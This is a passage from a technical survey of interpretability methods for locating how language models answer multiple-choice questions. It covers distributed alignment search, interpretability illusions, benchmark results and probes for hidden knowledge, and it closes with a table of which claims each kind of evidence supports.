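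The state (−1, −1, −1) also shows how a patch can take a model outside its normal range. None of the four options produces this query, and later components may respond to it in ways that reveal little about ordinary prompts. Plotting the patched activations beside unpatched ones can help a researcher notice this. Patching more of the activation may help avoid the problem, but it increases the risk of carrying over other information.

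A comparison between two places in the model should use the same number of dimensions, because a larger subspace captures more by chance. In GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, a random direction has on average half its length inside any subspace of 192 dimensions. A random subspace of the same size is therefore a useful control. Wong and colleagues' patch after the last option failed even though it covered more dimensions than their effective patch at the option boundaries, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. The patch may have covered the wrong dimensions, because they came from a probe trained to read the answer, not to change it.

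### Learning which subspace to patch

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, trains the subspace for its effect on the output. It starts from a *causal model*, a simple description of how the language model might solve the task. For multiple-choice questions, the description could be "find the position of the correct option, then look up its symbol". The search for the position works as follows:

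1. Choose a layer, a token and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Collect pairs of base and source prompts. For each pair, use the causal model to work out what the base prompt's answer should become if only the position came from the source prompt.
3. Start with $k$ random directions at right angles to one another, and put them in the columns of a matrix $R$.
4. Patch the part of the activation that lies in their subspace: $h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$.
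5. Run the remaining layers and adjust $R$ to make the expected answer more probable. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then test the subspace on new ones.

With log probability as the measure of success, the training objective is

$$\max_{R^\top R = I} \sum_{(b,c)} \log P\left(y_{b,c} \mid b,\; h \leftarrow h_{\text{patched}}\right)$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the base and source prompts and $y_{b,c}$ is the answer the causal model predicts. Other measures also work. Makelov and colleagues trained on the logit difference between the two names. The usual test score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs for which the patched language model gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

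*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether items are equal and one on whether one word entails another. In the entailment experiment, the aligned subspace consisted of smaller representations of the individual words. An alignment can therefore score perfectly even when the model's mechanism is more detailed than the one the researcher had in mind.

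The original method also requires a manual search for the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which uses a mask over the dimensions to learn this number during training.

### Separating position from symbol in MIB

Mueller and colleagues used this approach to test whether models first find the position of the correct option and then retrieve its symbol. Suppose the base prompt lists "A. white, B. green, C. black, D. pink" and the source prompt lists "Q. white, Z. black, R. green, X. pink", with green correct in both. Patching the position from the source, where green is third, should make the model answer "C", the third symbol in the base prompt. Patching the symbol should make it answer "R".

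The benchmark also includes pairs that differ only in the position of the answer or only in the labels. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the colour questions, and the first two on ARC-Easy. The researchers left out questions on which the model answered either prompt wrongly. They patched the residual stream at the last token and at the letter of the correct option, and compared five ways of choosing what to patch:

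- DAS learns new directions, as described above.
- A mask selects some of the activation's ordinary dimensions.
- The same kind of mask selects *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most.
- The mask selects features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rebuild activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time.
- The last method replaces the whole activation.

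The tables give interchange-intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first table covers the position of the answer.

| Method | Gemma, colours | Llama, colours | Qwen, colours | Gemma, ARC | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Ordinary dimensions | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
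| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

The second is for the symbol to output.

| Method | Gemma, colours | Llama, colours | Qwen, colours | Gemma, ARC | Llama, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) | 88 (94) | 88 (99) |
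| Ordinary dimensions | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) | 82 (99) | 85 (100) |
| Principal components | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) | 78 (98) | 84 (100) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | – | 70 (89) | 74 (94) |
| Whole activation | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) | 63 (100) | 68 (100) |

The symbol is easy to find, since replacing the whole activation in at least one layer transfers it almost every time. The position is harder to isolate in Gemma and Llama, where replacing the whole activation scores 68% to 77% at best and DAS scores 84% to 93%. In Qwen, replacing the whole activation reaches 99% for both position and symbol. These two scores can't come from the same layer and token, because when a pair differs in both position and labels, transferring the position requires a different answer from transferring the symbol. This is good evidence that position and symbol are separate in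 these models, as Wiegreffe and colleagues suggested for Olmo.

Pairs that differ only in their labels inflate the averages for position. Patching the position should leave the answer unchanged for these pairs, so even a patch that does nothing counts as correct.

DAS has the best average in every column. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since only DAS uses the causal model to build its directions. The masks use the causal model just to choose among existing directions. Comparing those existing directions is more informative. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find meaningful features, but they average below ordinary dimensions in every column where both have a score. Principal components do especially badly on the colour questions, perhaps because about 100 training examples are too few to estimate them well.

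Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported later results on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team entered two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On the colour questions in Llama, the more flexible extension raised the average score for position from 77% to 81% and the best layer's score from 91% to 94%. In Qwen, it raised the average from 78% to 81%. These gains are too small to mean much because the private test set has only 50 colour questions. Nobody entered a method for ARC.

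In MIB, Mueller and colleagues patched other tokens, so their results don't show what the position signal after the last option does. Running the same search at the newlines there, on pairs of prompts in which the correct option changes position, would test this better than using a subspace taken from a probe.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Because DAS looks for any direction that changes the output, it can find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*. For example, an activation might have two dimensions, $u$ and $v$. The first varies with the answer, but no later component reads it. Later components read $v$, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Patching $u$ alone therefore has no effect, and neither does patching $v$ alone, because its value is the same in both prompts.

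Now patch along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a prompt with activation $(1,0)$ into one with activation $(0,0)$:

$$(0,0) + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - 0\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The difference in $u$ has moved $v$ to 0.5, and later components respond to $v$. The output changes as if the patch had replaced the model's representation of the answer, but the model stores no answer here that later components can use. Makelov and colleagues call $u$ *causally disconnected* and $v$ *dormant*.

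They found this in GPT-2 Small. An earlier study had concluded that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to choosing between the two names, but DAS found a direction in its hidden vector that seemed to control the choice. They compared it with a direction DAS found in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the names that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the average preference reversed.

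| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole hidden vector | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, row-space part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its null-space part, which by itself can't affect the output. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when only its row-space part is left, which here means the part that can affect where three name-copying heads attend. The illusion also appeared with 100-dimensional subspaces and when GPT-2 XL recalled facts about landmarks.

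Makelov and colleagues' experiments suggest several safeguards:

- Remove the part of the direction that later weights can't read, and repeat the patch.
- Patch the whole component. If this does nothing while one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction is suspect.
- Check that the part later weights can read really varies between ordinary prompts.
- Prefer the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at that token goes through it.
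- Look for the components that write to the direction and those that read it.
- Test on new words and sentence templates, since DAS can overfit when its training data contain only a few names.

In Llama, Wong and colleagues' probe direction at the option boundaries had a much larger effect than the whole activation, which fits the second warning sign. This doesn't seem to be an illusion, because they patched the residual stream and a probe trained only to read the answer is unlikely to include a dormant direction. In MIB, DAS can outperform patching the whole activation simply because the whole activation contains the source prompt's symbol as well as the position.

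### The reply to the illusion argument

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the row-space test can reject a faithful direction. Its example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used. The network copies its input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so $(0,0,1)$ should count as a faithful direction. Patching along it from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives an output of 5, as expected. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with only the row-space part of this direction, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives 1.8.

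The calculation leaves the row-space part at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along a subspace normally uses directions of length 1. Rescaling the row-space part to that length gives an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors have the same row-space part after rescaling. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

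Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. They think a patch that flips 4.2% of answers has failed to find any structure, and they routinely see much higher accuracies in their own work, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component rarely flips an answer by itself, but that three components with effects of this size would do so together. The objection also applies less to their experiments on factual recall, where the patches did change the model's answers.

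The deeper disagreement is over whether to call these effects an "illusion". Wu and colleagues think they reflect how networks distribute information, and see no reason why a faithful representation should avoid the null space. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden vector makes the two directions swap roles. They reply that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. Their distinction seems worth keeping for localisation, because a direction that controls the answer only after a patch doesn't show where the model keeps the answer on ordinary prompts.

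### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that each variable lies in a linear subspace. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this assumption, under fairly weak conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any neural network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One condition is that different prompts produce different activations, so the map can work roughly as a lookup table. It identifies the prompt from its activation, assigns the value that the algorithm's variable should have, and turns a changed value into another activation that produces the required output.

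In their experiments, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. The maps also succeeded in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. A perfect score with such maps is therefore not evidence that the model follows the algorithm.

Linear maps avoid this problem but may miss information that a model stores in another form, and there is no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow beyond them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends linear maps by noting that no pretrained large language model was known to hold a causal variable in a non-linear form, although some small networks trained on artificial tasks do. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode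 some concepts non-linearly, but a model doesn't necessarily use a concept that can be read this way.

Restricting the map to linear subspaces isn't a complete safeguard either. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's MLP with random ones, they could still find a single direction in its hidden vector with an even stronger effect than before. Several algorithms may also fit one network equally well. Sutter and colleagues note that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrates this problem.

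Comparing trained and untrained models partly answers this question. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. If a simple map works in a trained model but not in an untrained copy, its success is evidence about what the model has learned. Arad and colleagues likewise call for more controls on the non-linear methods in MIB. MIB's evidence for a separate position signal doesn't depend on those methods, since linear DAS scored nearly as well. Running the same linear search on untrained copies of the models would show how much of its score comes from the search itself.

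## What multiple-choice evidence shows about a model's knowledge

If a researcher finds the attention heads that produce the answer letter and a direction at the option boundaries that changes it, these findings explain how the model picks one of four printed answers. They may also be evidence about what the model knows, depending on what "knows" means.

A model can recognise, produce or use a fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It *recognises* the answer if it picks Canberra from a list of four cities. It *produces* the answer if it writes "Canberra" without a list. It *uses* the fact if it relies on it without being asked for it, such as when planning a visit to the Australian parliament. A multiple-choice question tests only recognition, and a correct letter is weak evidence even of that if the model could have chosen it without seeing the question.

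### Answering without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) deleted the questions from three benchmarks (the harder ARC questions, MMLU and HellaSwag) and gave only the options to four models: Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. Each prompt began with solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than the majority baseline, which always picks the most common correct letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it got 58.5% right. HellaSwag may be unusually easy to answer this way because people wrote its correct endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two can differ in style.

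The researchers investigated three possible causes. To test for memorised answers, they kept the question but made the options useless, for example by leaving them blank or printing the correct text beside all four letters. Accuracy then rose above the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. This rules out simple recall of the letter, but not recall of the option texts.

Next, they gave the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. The models did worse this way on ARC and MMLU than when given all four options together, so they were probably comparing the options. For instance, an even number stands out among three odd ones.

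Finally, the models guessed the missing question and then answered their own guess. They were about as accurate as when they answered directly from the options. In a sample of 43 correct answers by Llama on ARC where the guessed question had an answer among the options, 42% of the guesses matched the meaning of the original question. Guessing the question can therefore explain some of the correct answers but not all.

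The effect persists in newer models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance without the question, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 cases when they had the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they didn't.

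The 2025 study argues that models often reach such scores by legitimate inference, though critics commonly treat the scores as a sign of cheating, meaning that the model exploits careless question writing. The researchers read 180 written explanations for ARC questions and found some shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it then chose correctly, compared with 9% of those where it chose wrongly.

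This is reasonable evidence that the models use real knowledge, with two reservations. The models' written explanations passed three standard checks but may not describe how the models reached their answers. The researchers also can't rule out that the models saw these public questions in training, although no guess repeated the original wording.

The dispute matters less for a localisation study, because a correct letter doesn't show that the model answered the question it was given, whether the model cheats or infers. A correctness score at an option boundary doesn't show this either, since it may partly reflect how plausible the option sounds by itself.

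Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3 0.6B a list of premises and asked it a yes/no question about whether a conclusion followed. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.962. It still reached 0.817 when they removed the premises, although validity can't be judged without them. That second score depended on how the researchers had made the invalid conclusions. The probe reached 0.933 without the premises if they had negated a sentence, but only 0.592 if they had swapped who did what to whom. With the premises, it reached 0.915 on the swapped sentences.

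The equivalent control for multiple-choice questions is to run the correctness probe on prompts without the question. Only the accuracy lost without the question can be evidence that the model has compared the option with the question. The colour questions are safer than ARC because nothing about the colours themselves shows which one is correct.

### Removing the correct option

Wang and colleagues tested recognition by replacing the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right choice. In a second condition, they kept the correct option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong one. They ran six models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on MathQA and SciQ, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, giving 24 comparisons per condition.

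| Change to the options | Median fall in accuracy | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" replaces the correct option | 34.6 points | 24 of 24 |
| "None of the above" is an extra wrong option | 1.2 points | 3 of 24 |

A model that worked out the answer and then looked for it in the list should detect when it is missing. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on the correct option being there, and describe this as matching options rather than reasoning. On MathQA, reasoning before answering raised the ordinary accuracy of Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3 and reduced how far it fell when the correct option was missing, but Llama 3.1's accuracy still fell a great deal. On SciQ, the fall was large with or without this reasoning.

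The dependence is real, but the test doesn't show that the models lack the knowledge. Suppose a model gives the four options correctness scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and picks the highest. If "none of the above" replaces the best option, the model has to judge that 0.4 is too low, rather than find the highest score. The mechanisms described in earlier sections, in which a head attends to the best match, have no obvious way to make that judgment.

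The models may also avoid the phrase "none of the above". This would explain both rows of the table, since a model that never chose it would lose almost all its accuracy in the first condition and none in the second. Running the test only on questions that the model answers correctly in free text would help separate this problem from missing knowledge. If the model still rejects "none of the above" on those questions, the failure is in how it uses the format.

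### The letter and the written answer

Nearly all the localisation studies explain the probabilities of the letters at the answer position. If the model wrote out its reply instead, it might begin with other words and reach a different answer. Wong and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Tsvilodub and colleagues and by a different Wang and colleagues, as evidence that the most probable letter often differs from the written answer. So a mechanism that produces the most probable letter may not produce the answer a user would read.

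Villuri and colleagues compared the same two measures on their yes/no task in three sizes of Qwen3. The *forced choice* is whichever of "YES" and "NO" has the higher logit. The *written answer* is what the model generates when asked for exactly one word.

| Model | Forced choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.3% | 84.8% |

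The largest model's written answers score lower than the middle one's, but the researchers counted 113 of its 1,200 replies as wrong because they contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Of the rest, 93.7% were correct. So most of the mismatch between replies and logits comes from replies that don't follow the instruction rather than replies that contradict the logits. This is a milder problem than the one reported in 2024, though a task with two answers and a strict instruction leaves less room for disagreement than an ordinary exam question.

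The choice of symbols can distort results more. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one order of the options, the difference between the two letters' logits in Qwen3 4B had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. The model had evidently distinguished the conclusions that followed from those that didn't, but matched them to the wrong letters. A model that has the knowledge can therefore have an accuracy far below chance, which is one more reason to look at the letters' scores as well as the accuracy.

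A localisation study can address the mismatch with little extra work. The researcher lets the model write its reply to the same prompts, reports how often the reply agrees with the most probable letter, and repeats the main patching experiment on the written replies.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

The opposite possibility is that a model has knowledge that neither its letter nor its written answer reveals. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give this idea a definition that can be measured. They treat knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$,

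$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\{S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\}$$

where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, and an *internal* score may use its activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external one.

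The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions without answer options, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The researchers then used three external scores for each answer: the probability that the model would write it, the same probability corrected for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether it was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations after the question and answer.

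One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, corrected for length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" | 5 of 8 |
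| Linear probe | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked answers better than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. Its average was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's, but the gap ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts. The share is 7.2% if we count only the cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%.

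Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts the model knows perfectly but can't state. "Perfectly" refers only to the ranking. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 0.465 probability of being correct and "Volvo" only 0.080, so both answers were more likely wrong than right by the probe's estimate. Some cases may also be due to luck. With four wrong candidates, random scores would rank the reference answer first one time in five, although with hundreds of candidates they almost never would.

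Their results also show the size of the gap between recognising an answer and producing it. When the model wrote its most likely answer word by word, average accuracy was 21.2%. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised it to 23.7%, and adding the reference answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. That last step supplies the correct answer without adding to the model's knowledge. Multiple-choice questions also supply the correct answer, so a correctness score at an option boundary is evidence of recognition, the kind of knowledge that the 32.0% figure measures.

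### How much of this knowledge is hidden?

The main objection comes from Villuri and colleagues, who argue that most "hidden knowledge" is already visible in the output logits. Their smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, while a linear probe separated the two halves with an AUC of 0.964. This looks like a clear case of a model that knows more than it shows. But the model's choice depends on the difference between two logits,

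$$m = \text{logit}(\text{YES}) - \text{logit}(\text{NO})$$

and it answers "YES" whenever $m$ is above 0. The difference was positive for every conclusion, yet it tended to be larger for the valid ones, with an AUC of 0.887. Suppose a valid conclusion has a difference of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5. The model accepts both, but a threshold of 2.93 would accept only the first.

The researchers obtained about the same threshold when they fitted this one number on 29 of their 30 types of argument and tested it on the remaining one. It raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0% without using the model's activations. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly because the examples moved the logit differences back towards zero. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUC of 0.989 and the logit difference had an AUC of 0.980, so the probe added very little.

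The objection is strong against any study that compares a probe with a model's plain accuracy, including multiple-choice studies, where a preference for one letter has the same effect as a badly placed threshold. It is weaker against Gekhman and colleagues, who compared rankings within each question, because adding a constant to every score leaves a ranking unchanged. Their probe also did better than one of their external scores, the probability of "True", which is close to the logit difference that Villuri and colleagues recommend as a baseline.

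The two studies' results may differ because their tasks did. Villuri and colleagues put everything the model needed in the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to recall obscure facts. Testing more external scores, such as the probability of "True" after several solved examples, might narrow the gap further. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but only three were tested.

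*Masked by Consensus* (2026) raises a different doubt by comparing a probe on a model's own activations with probes on other models' activations, each predicting whether the first model will answer correctly. If another model's activations predict this just as well, the probe may be detecting easy questions rather than anything specific to the model under study. The paper also cites work that traced much of the reported accuracy of such probes to superficial patterns in the questions. A probe can't rank several answers to the same question well just by detecting that the question is easy, so this doubt applies more to probes that judge one answer per question than to the probe in *Inside-Out* or the top-1 accuracy Wong and colleagues report.

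### From listed options to free-form answers

A direct test of whether multiple-choice findings generalise is to apply a probe or direction found with options to questions without them. A probe with one output for each letter can't be tested this way because it can't represent a free-form answer, though it can be applied to other multiple-choice datasets. Boppana and colleagues trained letter probes for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on MMLU and applied them to GPQA-Diamond without retraining. The probes reached 67.8% and 50.7% respectively, and further training on 19 GPQA questions barely changed this. The probes therefore learned more than the subjects of MMLU, but both datasets have four lettered options, so the result doesn't show that the probes generalise beyond that format.

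Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found one subspace of the residual stream that carries the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and another that carries the model's prediction. Their method, KAPPA, edits the activations so that the two match, which reduced the gap between knowledge and prediction on several multiple-choice benchmarks. They report that the method also generalises to free-form settings. If the edit there uses the subspaces found with multiple-choice questions and clearly improves the answers, this would be evidence that choosing and writing an answer share part of their mechanism. Villuri and colleagues add that studies like this should first check how much of the gap would close if the output scores were corrected.

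Tests on free-form text also need a stricter baseline. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe on the activations did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.947 for the visible features and 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, and a probe can detect a fragment without access to the model's knowledge.

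*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) makes another comparison that such tests should include. It applies probes trained on question answering, yes/no verification and multiple choice to claims in open-ended biographies, and compares them with probes trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies. The biography-trained probes show how much a linear probe can recover from the activations in the new setting. Without them, a poor score might mean either that the multiple-choice direction doesn't transfer or that no linear probe would work there.

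The correctness score that Wong and colleagues found at the option boundaries would suit both comparisons, because their probe judges one option at a time. A researcher could give the model a question without options, append one candidate answer and a newline, and test whether the probe's direction still separates right answers from wrong ones. If it did, they could then change the score while the model writes its own answer. This second test would be needed to connect the direction to producing answers, since the first only concerns recognizing them.

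Some behavioural evidence also suggests that the abilities to choose and to produce answers overlap only in part. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) converts hard open-ended problems into easier formats, trains models on correct solutions to the converted problems, and then tests them on the originals. Accuracy on the originals was 11.1% after training on versions with four options, 15.5% with ten options, and 18.9% with fill-in-the-blank versions. So practice at choosing carries over to producing, but less than practice that resembles producing. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and flawed solutions that reached the correct answer by chance may have been included.

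These experiments are even further from measuring whether a model uses a fact. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Lehmann and colleagues, which found that models comparing two entities may have the facts they need but rely on surface cues instead. Correct answers to multiple-choice questions about each fact would not have revealed this.

### The case for the format

Researchers who use multiple-choice questions know most of these problems and have good reasons to continue. The first is experimental control, which is why Wang and colleagues chose the format for their probes. A fixed set of answers lets them extract comparable activations and change one option at a time. Patching needs closely matched pairs of prompts, which free text seldom allows.

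Multiple-choice questions are also easier to score, because a single pass through the model gives the answer. In *Inside-Out*, by contrast, each question required 1,000 sampled answers and a language model to judge them. Gekhman and colleagues name this computation as a main limitation and the reason they didn't test larger models. Errors in automatic scoring of free text can also create false findings. In the writing task of Villuri and colleagues, keyword matching counted 15.7% of one set of conclusions as correct, while careful judging accepted only 5.5%. Probes trained on the keyword labels appeared to work, even on new types of argument, because the labels depended on surface features of the text.

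Villuri and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion in favour of multiple-choice questions. They argue that nobody can establish that a model knows more than it shows when its answers are open-ended, because the visible text could explain a probe's success in too many other ways. They consider multiple-choice evidence trustworthy because a closed set of answers removes those explanations.

Multiple-choice answers also make results comparable. With four options, chance accuracy is 25% for every dataset and model. This is why Boppana and colleagues could move a probe from MMLU to GPQA without changing it, and why the layers found in Olmo, Llama and Qwen can be compared.

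These arguments justify using multiple-choice questions to study how a model selects and labels an answer, but claims about what a model can say or do are better tested with free text. Researchers can use multiple-choice questions, which allow good controls, to find a candidate mechanism and then test it without answer options.

### Which models and questions the evidence covers

Most of the localisation results come from small open models; the exceptions are those for Chinchilla, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The studies of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues and by Villuri and colleagues also used models no larger than 9 billion parameters. The answer probes for the larger models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS read the answer but don't show which components produce it.

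Probes may add less information beyond the output logits in larger models. In the yes/no task, the probe's AUC exceeded that of the logit difference by 0.076 in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.008 in the largest. However, these results cover only three models from one family, which is too few to establish a trend.

Nearly all the patching experiments study answers given in a single pass, but Balepur and colleagues note that many models now reason before they answer. The letter can then depend on text the model has just written, and the heads at the last token may be copying a conclusion from that text rather than selecting an option. Heads found with single-pass prompts therefore may not determine the answer when a model reasons first.

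Many studies use the same few English datasets (ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and the colour questions), so the questions are less varied than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues used only English to keep differences in tokenisation and translation out of the comparison, and they warn that other languages may give different internal patterns. Tokenisation could strongly affect findings about a particular token, such as the newline after an option. The exam questions are also public, so a model may have been trained on them together with their options.

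### The strongest claim each kind of evidence supports

Each claim in the table is limited to the models, prompts and questions in the experiment.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Correct letters on a copying task, in every position and with several sets of symbols | The model can find an option and output its label |
| Correct letters on real questions, well above the score without the question | The model uses the question to recognise the answer among these options |
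| A large fall in accuracy when "none of the above" replaces the correct option | The model's success depends on the correct option being in the list |
| A patch at the answer position that changes the letter | The patched activation carries information that can determine the letter |
| A correctness probe that works at the option boundaries and does much worse without the question | The activations there contain a comparison of the option with the question |
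| A change along that probe's direction that changes the letter, with controls for side effects | The model uses this information when it chooses among options |
| A probe that ranks supplied answers better than several corrected output scores | The activations distinguish right from wrong answers better than those output scores do |
| A direction found with options that reliably changes free-form answers | Choosing and writing an answer share part of their mechanism |
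| Correct free-form answers to differently worded questions | The model can produce the fact unaided |
| Success on tasks that need the fact but don't ask for it, and failure when an edit changes the fact | The model uses the fact |
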